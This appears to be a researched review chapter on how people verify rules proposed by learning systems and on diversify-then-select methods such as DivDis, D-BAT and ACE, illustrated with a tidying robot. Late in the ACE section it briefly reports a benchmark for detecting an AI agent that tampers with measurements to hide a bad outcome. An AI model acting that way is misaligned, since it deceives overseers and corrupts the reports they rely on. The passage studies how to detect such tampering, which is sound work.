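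Since confidence was such a poor guide to accuracy, asking people whether a specification seems good can't replace testing whether they can spot a bad one. *SpecSyn* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write program specifications. Seventeen graduate students rated its output from 1 to 5 for how well it helped them understand the program and how well it captured what the program was meant to do. The ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those for the reference specifications. This is good evidence that readers like the specifications, but the study didn't measure how often the students would have approved a wrong one.

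In the follow-up study *STL* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tried to make people better at the task by having them work through examples. Educators call this *active learning*, not to be confused with the machine-learning method of the same name. The agent now had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each of the 55 adults judged ten specifications, 43 to 97 symbols long, as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy on average.

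Before answering, two groups had to draw paths that the specification allowed, either three winning paths to call it valid or one losing path to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked that each path obeyed the specification.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing paths | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
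| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups beat chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly, even though drawing paths roughly doubled the time. These averages leave out eight people who had visibly given up.

Most of the rise in accuracy from 45 to 65 per cent comes from the drop from three possible answers to two. Participants beat random guessing by about 12 points in the earlier experiment and by 15 in the later one. In the later experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards "valid" did not clearly reappear. But with a few dozen people answering ten questions each, the experiment could have missed a moderate bias.

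The paths people drew reveal more than their scores. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to obey. When the specification was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who correctly called it invalid. Some correct answers therefore came with a losing path that the specification already forbade. These answers scored a point in the experiment, but a learner that asked for a counterexample would have gained nothing from them, because the rule and the goal both exclude the path.

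People who drew three proper winning paths and answered "valid" had followed their instructions exactly, but a fourth path could still lose. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing may have fixed people's attention on only some of the possibilities. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, it could lose only by missing the deadline.

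### What a yes is worth

How much a robot should trust its owner's yes depends on three numbers. Let π be the probability that the proposed rule is correct before anyone answers, a the probability that the owner accepts a correct rule, and f the probability that the owner accepts a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted rule is correct is

πa / (πa + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that the 65 per cent accuracy in the later experiment applied equally to valid and invalid specifications. This is an assumption, since Hurley and colleagues don't give separate rates, but it fits their finding that validity made no significant difference. Then a is 0.65 and f is 0.35, and the answers change the probabilities as follows:

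| Probability that the rule is correct before asking | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 6% |
| 25% | 38% | 15% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% |
| 90% | 94% | 83% |

If the robot proposes one of four equally likely rules and the owner says yes, the rule is still more likely wrong than right, so a yes from this owner adds only a little to other evidence.

The earlier experiment's results may have been worse. Half of its specifications were valid and overall accuracy was 45 per cent, so the accuracy rates on valid and invalid specifications add up to about 90 per cent. If accuracy was, say, 60 per cent on the valid ones, it was about 30 per cent on the invalid ones, where the other 70 per cent of answers were wrong. If all of those wrong answers had been "valid", participants would have accepted wrong specifications about ten points more often than correct ones, and an answer of "valid"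 would have been slight evidence against a specification. The gap would be the same for any other split between the two accuracy rates. This is the extreme case, because some of the wrong answers must have been the other kind of "invalid", which would still have warned a designer that something was amiss.

Errors become more likely if the learner keeps proposing rules until the person accepts one, because each wrong rule it proposes is another chance for a false acceptance. Suppose the robot proposes its four rules in random order, and the owner's answers are independent, with the same 65 per cent chance of accepting the right rule and 35 per cent chance of accepting a wrong one. The robot ends up with the right rule 38 per cent of the time, a wrong one 52 per cent of the time, and none in the remaining 10 per cent, when the owner rejects all four. With twenty rules, it finds the right one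 only about 9 per cent of the time.

Several people could check the same rule. Starting from four equally likely rules, seven people would all have to say yes before the probability that the rule is correct passed 95 per cent. That again assumes their errors are independent, and asking a whole household won't help if nobody in it thinks of the model ship.

Reducing false acceptances does far more than reducing mistaken rejections to raise the chance that an accepted rule is correct. If four rules are equally likely, and people accept the correct rule with probability a = 0.65 and a wrong one with probability f = 0.35, an accepted rule has a 38 per cent chance of being correct. Raising a to 0.95 increases that chance to 48 per cent, while cutting f to 0.05 instead increases it to 81 per cent.

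These rates come from long formulas about a game on a grid, so they aren't direct estimates for an owner who hears "put away toys". The owner will understand those three words and knows the house, but still has to think of the object on which the rule fails.

### Where people look for exceptions

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, studied how people search for a rule when they choose which cases to test. He told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. They could write down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and he told them each time whether the set fitted. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", and the students were to announce it when they felt highly confident that they had found it.

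Only six students announced the correct rule first. Twenty-two first announced a wrong one, most often "numbers that go up by two", and one announced nothing. Those 22 had tried fewer than four sets of numbers on average, and nearly all of the sets fitted their idea. They wrote 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, heard that both fitted the rule, and took this as proof. The six successful students tried eight sets on average, and more of these contradicted their current idea than agreed with it.

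Students didn't always change their minds when told they were wrong. In more than half of cases, the next set they tried still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected. One student announced that two was added each time, then that the middle number was the average of the others, then that neighbouring numbers differed by the same amount, and then that the same number was added each time. The last three are almost the same rule in different words. She tried 1, 4, 9 and found the answer only after all four had failed. A robot that rephrases its rule could similarly confuse its owner, who may mistake the new wording for a new rule.

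Wason's students, like the robot, were looking for a rule that somebody else knew. An owner can say what should happen to any object that comes to mind, so Wason's results apply to owners only in how they choose which objects to think about. There is also some evidence that people search better when the hypothesis isn't their own. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* reports that students looked for disconfirming evidence when they only had to evaluate hypotheses, but used another strategy when they also had to come up with them. This is encouraging for equivalence queries, although the people in the capture-the-flag experiment were also judging other people's rules and still approved too many.

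Many psychologists took Wason's result as a sign of "confirmation bias", a tendency to protect one's own beliefs. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, offer a less critical explanation. They say that people use a *positive test strategy*, which means checking a rule by looking at cases it covers. For example, an owner checking the rule "put away toys" thinks of toys. Whether this works depends on how the proposed rule and the target overlap.

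| Proposed rule | Target | Can a covered object expose the mistake? | Can an uncovered object expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | Toys on the floor | yes, a toy on a table | no |
| Toys on the floor | Toys | no | yes, a toy on a table |
| Red objects | Toys | yes, a red sock | yes, a blue toy car |
| Objects on tables | Toys on the floor | yes, any object on a table | yes, a toy on the floor |

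The strategy fails completely only in the second row, where the proposed rule covers part of the target and nothing outside it. Every toy on the floor belongs in the box, so the owner can think of a hundred of them without finding a counterexample. Wason deliberately put his students in this position. Any three numbers that go up by two are also in increasing order, so testing such triples could not refute the students' guess.

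Klayman and Ha argue that this arrangement is unusual, and that checking the cases a rule covers is often the quicker way to find a mistake. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 objects in a house belong in the box. The robot's rule also picks out 100 objects, but 20 of these are wrong, so it misses 20 that belong in the box. An owner who inspects a random object from the robot's pile has a one in five chance of finding a mistake, which is nine times the one in 45 chance among the 900 objects that the robot would leave.

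Their general formula shows what this depends on. Write h for the share of objects that the rule covers and t for the share that the target covers. Let z⁺ be the error rate among covered objects and z⁻ the error rate among the rest. The target consists of the covered objects that are correct and the uncovered ones that the rule misses, so t = h(1 − z⁺) + (1 − h)z⁻. Solving for z⁺ gives

z⁺ = 1 − t/h + ((1 − h)/h) z⁻.

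If the rule covers about as many objects as the target does, t/h is 1 and the first two terms cancel. Then z⁺ exceeds z⁻ whenever the rule covers less than half of all objects. Klayman and Ha think both conditions usually hold, because people tend to ask about uncommon things, such as a disease, and don't take a rule seriously if it predicts far too many or too few of them. In Wason's task, the target covers only about a sixth of all sets of three numbers. The students were misled because "numbers that go up by two" covers far fewer still.

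It also matters which mistake is worse. A manager who dreads hiring an incompetent person should check the people they would hire under the rule. Doctors who dread missing an infectious disease should check the people they would classify as healthy under the rule. An owner may not mind if the robot leaves a toy on a table, but may mind very much if it dismantles a display.

This defence of ordinary reasoning assumes that the proposed rules come from a person or from nature, but a learning program can systematically produce rules of the unfavourable kind. In Angluin's procedure for learning rules that list required features, each proposal covers only objects that the target also covers, so every proposal before the target falls in the second row of the table. An owner who considers only the objects a rule covers will therefore approve the first proposal that covers anything, probably "red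 toys on the floor". The majority vote of the robot's four original rules, "toys on the floor", has the same weakness, because "toys" and "objects on the floor" both cover everything it covers.

A learner could instead use a mirror-image method that Angluin mentions for rules made of alternatives, which starts with a rule that covers everything and strikes out alternatives as the person objects. Each proposed rule covers everything the correct rule covers, so its only mistakes are among the covered objects, where people tend to look. For example, a person would immediately object to "I will put away everything." However, the method has a weaker guarantee on the number of questions. For twenty yes-or-no features and alternatives that combine up to two of them, it is guaranteed to need at most 1,681 counterexamples, compared with 21 for a plain list of requirements.

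A simpler remedy may be for the robot to state both halves of its proposal. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task by Tweney and colleagues (1980) in which each set of numbers belonged to one of two categories, DAX and MED, instead of being right or wrong. DAX was the old rule, increasing order, and MED was everything else. Students treated these as two rules, tested each with cases that it covered, and did much better. A robot could similarly say, "I will put away toys on the floor, and I will leave everything else, including toys on tables." The owner would then come across the exception while checking a case covered by the second half. This would add only one sentence, but whether it works for owners as it did for students is an open question.

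The failures in capture the flag have a different cause. A specification was invalid if it allowed a losing plan, so any counterexample was among the cases it covered. People did check covered cases, but they picked plans that win. Klayman and Ha distinguish two kinds of "seeking disconfirmation", looking outside the rule and looking for the case most likely to break it. The task required the second, and only the participant with the suicidal robot seems to have had a method for it. The later experiment required three winning paths before a participant could answer "valid", which may even have encouraged people to look for winning plans instead.

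### Giving people less to search

An owner who can't think of an exception may still recognise one in a sample the robot has sorted. Balcan and Hanneke's *Robust Interactive Learning* analyses the *class-conditional query*, in which the learner names a label and asks for one instance in a given set that has it. The robot can check the whole sample with two such queries, asking whether anything in its "put away" pile should stay where it is and whether anything in its "leave" pile belongs in the box.

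People checking a rule about toys naturally look for toys, but they neglect to look among the objects that the robot would leave behind. The question about the "leave" pile directs the owner's search there. Balcan and Hanneke also show that these queries still work when some answers are wrong, and that learning with them can take fewer questions than ordinary labelling when the noise is bounded.

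The sample is the weak point. The mistake may be missing from it, and Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues argue in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) that searching a given set can also be harder than searching the world. Someone who wants a picture of a penguin can find a correctly tagged one on the internet in seconds, but the only penguin in a given set of images may have no tag. They also consider a filter for hate speech. A random batch of text will probably contain none, but an editor can find some with a simple web search or notice an obvious case that the filter missed.

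They therefore define a query called SEARCH, which has no fixed sample. The learner presents all its surviving hypotheses together, and the person returns an instance that every one of them gets wrong, with its correct label, or reports that there is none. Because all the survivors agree on such an instance, it tends to be a clear case rather than a borderline one. The person doesn't have to read the hypotheses, because a program can hide every instance on which they disagree and let the person search the rest.

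In the robot example, suppose again that the owner means "red toys", which is not among the four rules. At the start, SEARCH finds no object that all four rules get wrong, because they disagree about every kind of object except the two that the owner has already labelled. Labels on the red toy car and the red sock again leave only "toys", which is where the robot stopped before. With SEARCH, the robot then asks whether "toys" gets any object wrong, and the owner can point to a blue toy car. No rule on the list now fits all the answers, so the robot knows that the correct rule is missing from the list.

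The algorithm of Beygelzimer and colleagues uses this signal to decide when to consider more complicated rules. It starts with the simplest class, which may contain only the rule "put nothing away". In that case, the first SEARCH requests any object that belongs in the box. Each counterexample proves that the current class is too simple, and the learner moves to the smallest class that fits all the answers so far. Between counterexamples, it requests ordinary labels on instances where the remaining rules disagree.

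A single answer can replace many labels. Suppose the target is an unknown interval between 0 and 1, such as the range of sizes that counts as a toy. A learner that can only ask for labels may need about 1/ε of them to find a point inside the interval, or roughly 1,000 for an error of 0.001. Given one point inside, it can find each end with about ten labels, as it would any single cut-off point. For a target made of k separate intervals, the algorithm needs at most about k + log₂(1/ε) SEARCH queries, or 13 for three intervals at the same error. The remaining queries are for labels, which Beygelzimer and colleagues expect to take less effort.

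SEARCH makes counterexamples easier to find, but people can still accept a wrong rule. The proof of the error guarantee splits the instances into two groups. Where the surviving hypotheses disagree, the labels keep the error below ε. Where they agree, the proof takes the error to be zero, because the person has reported that no counterexample exists. If the person has merely failed to find one, the guarantee no longer covers those instances, and the error there could be large. In the model ship example, once "toys" is the only surviving hypothesis, the robot won't ask for labels on any more toys, so it will learn that the ship is an exception only if the owner remembers it.

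After watching people struggle to find losing paths, Hurley and colleagues propose having a program find candidate paths for people to judge. Signal temporal logic can measure by how wide a margin a path satisfies a formula, so a program could generate a varied set of paths that only just satisfy it and show them as likely problems. *STL Debugger*, a tool described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), already generates examples from a formula so that the person who wrote it can compare them with what they meant. Its developers used it while turning a list of dangerous driving situations into formulas, and say it helped even people with a background in logic. They base this on their own experience, not on a measurement of how many errors the examples exposed.

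The program that generates examples has the rule but no information about what the person wants, so it can only propose possible counterexamples. The person then labels each one instead of having to think of it. The program can only propose examples that its vocabulary can describe. If it describes objects only by colour, kind and position, it can show the owner a toy on a table, which may remind them of the model ship, but it can't show them a broken toy that belongs in the bin.

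## How does a learner produce several hypotheses and select one with a person's help?

Somebody had to write down the tidying robot's four rules before the robot could ask about them. A robot that learns from camera images has no such list. Ordinary training gives it a single neural network that fits the owner's examples, which may respond to redness, toys or a blend of both. Lee, Yao and Finn (2023), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method called DivDis. It first trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but give different answers on new data, then uses a few more labels to pick one.

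Training an ordinary network several times from different random starting points doesn't produce different hypotheses, because neural networks tend to settle on the simplest feature that fits, usually the same one each time. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with Waterbirds, a set of composite images that show birds against land or water. In their labelled data, every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land, so a network can fit the data perfectly using only the background. The test images contain all four combinations, and the score is the accuracy on the worst of the four. Two separately trained networks scored 34.8 per cent as an ensemble. Using labels to pick one of the two raised this only to 36.0 per cent, since labels can't do much to select a hypothesis when the candidates all rely on the same feature. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent.

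### Making the heads disagree

DivDis uses one network with several output layers, or *heads*. The shared part of the network turns an image into a list of features, and each head turns those features into its own prediction. Training needs both the labelled images and a set of unlabelled ones from the place where the classifier will work. For the robot, the unlabelled set could be photographs of everything else in the house.

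Training minimises a sum of three terms. The first is the usual *cross-entropy* loss, which is small when a head gives high probability to the correct labels, so every head has to fit the owner's examples.

The second term applies to each pair of heads and uses only the unlabelled images. Write p(a, b) for the share of those images on which head i predicts a and head j predicts b, and pᵢ(a) and pⱼ(b) for how often each head makes its prediction overall. The penalty is the *mutual information* between the two heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

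L_MI(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (pᵢ(a) pⱼ(b)) ], summed over all pairs of answers.

Suppose the house contains equal numbers of red toys, toys of other colours, red things that aren't toys, and things that are neither. If one head has learned "toys", the penalty depends on the second head as follows:

| What the second head puts away | Share of objects on which the heads differ | Mutual information |
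|---|---|---|
| Toys | 0% | 1 bit |
| Everything except toys | 100% | 1 bit |
| Red objects | 50% | 0 bits |

The penalty is the same for a head that reverses all of another head's answers as for one that copies them. Lee and colleagues designed it this way because the reversing head still relies on the same feature. The penalty disappears only when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's.

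A head could also avoid the penalty by answering "leave" for every unlabelled image, since a constant answer reveals nothing. The third term prevents this by comparing how often a head gives each answer with an expected share p(a), which usually comes from the labelled data:

L_reg(i) = Σ pᵢ(a) log [ pᵢ(a) / p(a) ].

If the learner expects to put away half of the objects, a head that never puts anything away pays one bit. The complete objective is

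Σᵢ L_xent(i) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(i),

where L_xent is the cross-entropy loss and the designer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. In an experiment with points on a plane, two heads first learned much the same boundary and then moved apart until each relied on a different feature.

These penalties differ across the robot's four rules. If all eight kinds of object are equally common, "toys", "red objects" and "objects on the floor" are independent of one another and incur no penalty. "Toys on the floor" shares 0.31 bits of information with each of "toys" and "objects on the floor", and incurs a further penalty of 0.19 bits because it covers only a quarter of the objects. A fourth head could avoid all these penalties by learning "put away anything that has exactly one or all three of the features". That absurd rule fits the owner's examples, covers half of the objects and is independent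 of each single feature. The objective doesn't favour the sensible rule, so the learner relies on the absurd one being hard for neural networks to learn.

### Picking a head with a few labels

Once the heads differ, DivDis adds up the distances between their predictions for each unlabelled image and ranks the images by this total. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that predicted the most of those labels correctly. The person therefore helps select a whole hypothesis, but judges only single images and never sees the competing rules.

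The ranking uses disagreement between heads because a single network's uncertainty can be a poor guide. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a network that has learned a misleading feature is often confident and wrong on the cases that would expose the mistake. For example, a network that has learned "red objects" is confident about the red sock, so its uncertainty would not prompt a question about it.

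Suppose the robot has four heads, one for each of its rules, and the owner means "toys on the floor". The robot asks for three labels, and the heads predict the following:

| Head | Red toy car on a table | Red sock on the floor | Blue toy car on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | put away | leave | put away |
| Red objects | put away | put away | leave |
| Objects on the floor | leave | put away | put away |
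| Toys on the floor | leave | leave | put away |
| Pairs of heads that disagree, out of 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The next table gives the number of labels that each head matches, first when the owner makes no mistakes and then with one wrong label:

| Owner's labels | Toys | Red objects | Objects on the floor | Toys on the floor | Head selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | toys on the floor |
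| Wrong about the blue car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | toys on the floor |
| Wrong about the red car | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | toys |
| Wrong about the sock | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | objects on the floor |

The mistake about the blue car does no harm, because the correct head loses only one point and still has the highest score. A learner that deleted every hypothesis contradicted by a label would have had none left. Either of the other mistakes leads the robot to choose the wrong head, and that head matches all three labels, so the labels give no sign of an error.

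To tolerate any one wrong label, the robot would need six labels: three for different red toys on tables, and three for different red things on the floor that aren't toys. It could then go by the majority in each group. It needs three in each group because the correct head's predictions must differ from each rival's on at least three of the labelled objects. Only toys off the floor can distinguish "toys" from "toys on the floor", and only other things on the floor can distinguish "objects on the floor" from "toys on the floor".

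The ranking can also waste labels, because it scores each image separately. If the house is full of red toys on tables, all three questions may be about those, and their labels will leave two of the heads tied. This can't happen with only two heads, because a label on any image where they differ favours one of them. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most of their experiments.

If the person labels randomly chosen images instead, a formula gives the number that is enough. With N heads, a gap Δ between the error rates of the best head and the second best, and a permitted failure probability δ, it is

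m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ².

For four heads, a gap of 30 percentage points and δ = 0.05, this comes to 113 labels. Forty heads would need 164. If the gap were only 10 points, four heads would need more than 1,000 labels, but choosing the second-best head would then matter less.

Asking about disagreements took far fewer labels. One experiment joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, 0 always came with a car and 1 with a truck. A single label on a disputed image was enough to find the head that recognised the vehicle, whereas random selection worked with 32 labels. On Waterbirds and a set of celebrity photographs, DivDis with four labels outperformed two methods that retrained on 128. All of these labels came from the datasets, and nobody tested wrong ones. The results therefore show how many correct labels the method needs, but not how well people would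 supply them. Lee and colleagues also suggest letting a person compare visualisations of what each head responds to.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method that uses labels more carefully. It starts from a collection of finished classifiers and keeps a running estimate of the probability that each is the best. It uses both agreement and disagreement among the classifiers to choose the next image to label. Across 26 benchmark tasks, it cut the labels needed to find the best classifier by more than 70 per cent compared with the previous best method. Those tasks are a broader collection than Lee and colleagues used, but *AgentSSL* (2026) still describes evaluations in this area as limited in size and in the variety of candidates.

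*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) combines the heads' predictions instead of choosing a single head, and gives more weight to the heads that best match a small labelled set. That could reduce the effect of the mistake about the red car. Suppose the robot weights its heads as Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe weight hypotheses, and assumes that each label is right with probability 0.9. After the mistake, "toys" holds 88 per cent of the weight and "toys on the floor" about 10 per cent. A correct label on a second red toy on a table would make their weights equal, and one on a third would put "toys on the floor", the right rule, ahead.

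### Disagreeing on everything

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate networks one after another. The first learns from the labelled data in the ordinary way. The second must also fit the labels, but it pays a penalty whenever it agrees with the first on an unlabelled image. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to "put away", the penalty is

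−ln [ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ].

The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks give different answers. If both are 90 per cent sure that an object should go in the box, this probability is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second network is instead 90 per cent sure that the object should stay, the penalty falls to 0.20. Pagliardini and colleagues trained the networks one after another because training them together was unstable.

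They reported the accuracy of the better of two networks on several tasks. In one, the colour of a handwritten digit showed which digit it was during training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 12.3 per cent, little better than guessing among ten digits, and D-BAT scored 90.2 per cent. Accuracy at detecting cancer on tissue slides from a new hospital rose from 80.3 to 93.1 per cent. Accuracy on pictures of 65 kinds of everyday item barely changed.

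D-BAT's score depended a lot on which unlabelled images it used. On images that joined digits to cars and trucks, an ordinary network scored 50 per cent, and D-BAT scored 73.3 per cent when its unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images. It scored 58.0 per cent when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things in place of vehicles. On the tissue slides, its score fell from 93.1 to 88.8 per cent when the unlabelled images came from yet another hospital.

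In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this dependence by varying how often the digit and the vehicle pointed to different labels in the unlabelled images. D-BAT worked best when the two always disagreed, and DivDis when they disagreed half the time. At other rates of disagreement, each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy, and neither adjusting the weight of the penalty nor training more hypotheses made up for the loss.

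The formulas explain this. Suppose 90 per cent of the objects in a house are either red toys or neither red nor toys, and the rest are divided equally between blue toys and red socks. The rules "toys" and "red objects" then agree on nine objects out of ten. The robot should find both rules, but DivDis penalizes the pair for having 0.53 bits of mutual information. It can reduce that penalty by making the heads disagree on objects that both rules would treat alike. D-BAT rewards disagreement on all of those objects. Both methods therefore push the heads away from the rules that the owner might have meant.

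### Disagreeing only where it makes sense

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, propose a method that asks for less disagreement. They call the share of unlabelled cases on which the intended hypotheses differ the *mix rate*. It is 10 per cent in the house just described. ACE needs only a lower bound on this rate. With two heads, it trains on each batch of unlabelled images as follows:

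1. For each image, multiply the heads' probabilities to find how likely it is that the first head answers "put away" and the second "leave". Do the same for the opposite pair of answers.
2. For each of the two pairs of answers, keep only the k images on which it is most likely. The lower bound determines k.
3. Treat the kept answers as if they were correct labels, and train each head to give its own answer with more confidence. Ignore all the other unlabelled images.

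The loss for the first group is the average of −log p₁(put away) − log p₂(leave) over its images, and the second group has the same loss with the answers swapped. With a batch of 64 images and a lower bound of 0.1, k is 3, so ACE trains the heads to disagree on only three images in each direction. With a lower bound of 0.5, k is 16. ACE raises the bound gradually from zero so that the heads are first trained to disagree on the few images where they already differ most.

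The disagreement is *selective* because it excludes most images, so the heads can still agree on red toys. It is also *confident* because each head is trained towards a definite answer. This training pushes the head's boundary away from the images and into the gaps between groups of them, where Daniels and colleagues expect the boundaries of human concepts to lie. Nothing in DivDis pushes boundaries into these gaps, so its heads can learn a mixture of two concepts.

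They prove that the intended pair of hypotheses gets the lowest possible loss under ACE whenever the lower bound holds in each direction. Under DivDis, the intended pair gets the lowest loss at only one mix rate, which is one half if each hypothesis puts away half of the cases. Under D-BAT, it does so only when the hypotheses differ on every case. Training may still not find the intended pair, because other pairs may reach the same loss.

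Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets of points, images and text, with mix rates from 0.1 to 1. The results followed the theory fairly closely. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1 but lost accuracy as the rate rose. ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at rates of 0.5 and above, and did badly below that. DivDis again peaked at a rate of 0.5, and D-BAT at 1. ACE therefore still depends on the unlabelled data, but the designer can adjust its bound to suit that data.

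They also ran the methods on the original Waterbirds images, in which a few labelled birds do appear against the "wrong" background:

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Bird accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
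| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

For someone who wants a bird classifier, ACE with the higher bound has no clear advantage over DivDis, because the three-point difference on the worst combination is well within the variation between DivDis runs. But the second head of ACE is a much better background classifier, so ACE's two candidates are closer to rules a person might have in mind, one for the bird and one for the background. D-BAT probably did poorly because its first network learned a blend of bird and background, which left the second with no clear rule to differ from. When Daniels and colleagues provided separate labels for the background, D-BAT's bird accuracy rose to 89.6 per cent.

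Another test required a classifier to tell whether an AI agent had achieved a good outcome or had tampered with the measurements to hide a bad one. Methods were scored by the probability that they rank a genuine success above a faked one. On a benchmark called "Diamond in a Vault", ACE came within 0.01 of the best existing method, which scored 0.985. On a second benchmark, ACE beat DivDis by a wider margin but again fell short of the best method, which uses differences between the individual measurements that ACE ignores. The two hypotheses here, "the measurements look good" and "the outcome is good", can disagree only when the measurements look good and the outcome is bad, because the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. Similarly, "toys" and "toys on the floor" can disagree only when there are toys but none on the floor. ACE can handle such pairs by dropping one half of its loss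 if the designer knows about the relationship in advance.

The main practical difficulty is choosing the lower bound. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several bounds and watching the loss on images held back from training. In theory, the loss stays about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rises. This signal was very strong on their artificial images and moderate on photographs. However, they chose the threshold for a "substantial" rise knowing the true answers, and they call it somewhat ad hoc.

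The penalty is another open problem, because a training procedure can't maximise disagreement directly and instead minimises a smoother stand-in. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proves that some stand-ins are inconsistent, meaning that minimising them doesn't necessarily produce the greatest disagreement. Its examples include a test for harmful changes in data, and it offers a different stand-in that might also give methods like D-BAT a stronger theoretical basis.

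### When the right hypothesis is among the heads

Selection can only return one of the heads, so Benoit and colleagues consider the training stage more critical. In their experiments, they assume that somebody picks the best hypothesis. Daniels and colleagues likewise used the correct test labels to match heads to concepts. Their accuracies are what an ideal selector would get, and a person with three labels could do worse.

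The right head can exist only if the unlabelled data contains cases on which the hypotheses differ. If every toy in the robot's photographs is red and everything red is a toy, no penalty on disagreement can separate the two rules. Benoit and colleagues found that both methods fell to chance as the data approached this perfect correlation. A similar limit applies to learning from several environments, such as different hospitals. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the environments don't vary a misleading feature in a distinguishable way, even unlimited data may not identify the right features.

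Collecting suitable unlabelled data may require already knowing which shortcut a classifier could learn. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. Many of the patients had already been treated with a drain, so a classifier could detect the drain instead of the disease. The researchers chose unlabelled images in which half the patients had a drain, which they could do only because they knew about this shortcut. Even then, the score for patients without a drain rose only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.737, where guessing would score 0.5.

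Heads can also disagree for irrelevant reasons. If the unlabelled images differ as a group from the owner's examples, a head can learn to recognise the group. Suppose the owner's examples are daytime photographs and the unlabelled ones were taken at night. One head could learn "toys" and another "toys by day, everything else by night". They would disagree on every unlabelled image, though neither had learned about colour. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in D-BAT, and Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a similar one in ACE. The usefulness of disagreement depends heavily on the choice of images. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a related method that trains heads to agree on clear images and disagree on blurred copies. This may help a system notice unfamiliar inputs, as intended, but it wouldn't help the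 robot choose between the two rules, because a blurred red toy is still red and still a toy.

The number of heads matters too, though adding more isn't a general remedy. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on collages of four small pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the label. They then measured how well the best head could use each picture by itself:

| Picture | Two heads | Four heads | Best achievable |
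|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Item of clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Photograph of an object | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two on every picture, but none of the four did much better than guessing on the photograph. A model can therefore have as many heads as features and still have no head that learns one of them. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from more than two hypotheses on tasks such as Waterbirds, where two features compete. With DivDis, the worst-combination score was 49.4 per cent for two heads and 48.4 per cent for five, and performance fell when they tried as many as 64.

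They also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. For n unlabelled cases, there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses that all differ from one another on at least half of the cases, while none is right about more than half. For example, if the robot's owner means "red objects", both the red toy car on the table and the red sock on the floor should be put away. The heads "toys", "objects on the floor" and "toys on the floor" all differ from one another on at least one of these two objects, but none is right about both.

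Diverse training relies on networks finding some rules easier to learn than others, so the outcome depends on the type of network. In Benoit and colleagues' tests, the second-best network scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower than the best, and no type was best on every dataset. In another of their experiments, changing only the unlabelled images reduced the accuracy of a simple network from 89 to 55 per cent and raised that of a more elaborate image network from 57 to 77 per cent. A designer therefore can't choose a network before choosing the unlabelled data.

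Sharing most of a network between heads saves computation but makes it easier for the heads to end up alike. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examines BatchEnsemble, another method that shares weights, which does not penalize its members for agreeing. In a small test on handwritten digits, the members almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar data, whereas separately trained networks did.

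A missing hypothesis is hard to detect from the labels. Suppose the owner means "red toys" and correctly says to put away the red toy car and leave the red sock and the blue toy car. "Toys" and "red objects" each match two of the three labels, and the other heads match fewer. The lack of a head that matches all three could mean that the right rule is missing, but an owner who means "toys" and makes one mistake about the blue car would give the same labels. The robot could tell these owners apart by asking about more blue toys. DivDis has no such check and returns its most accurate head, however low its accuracy.

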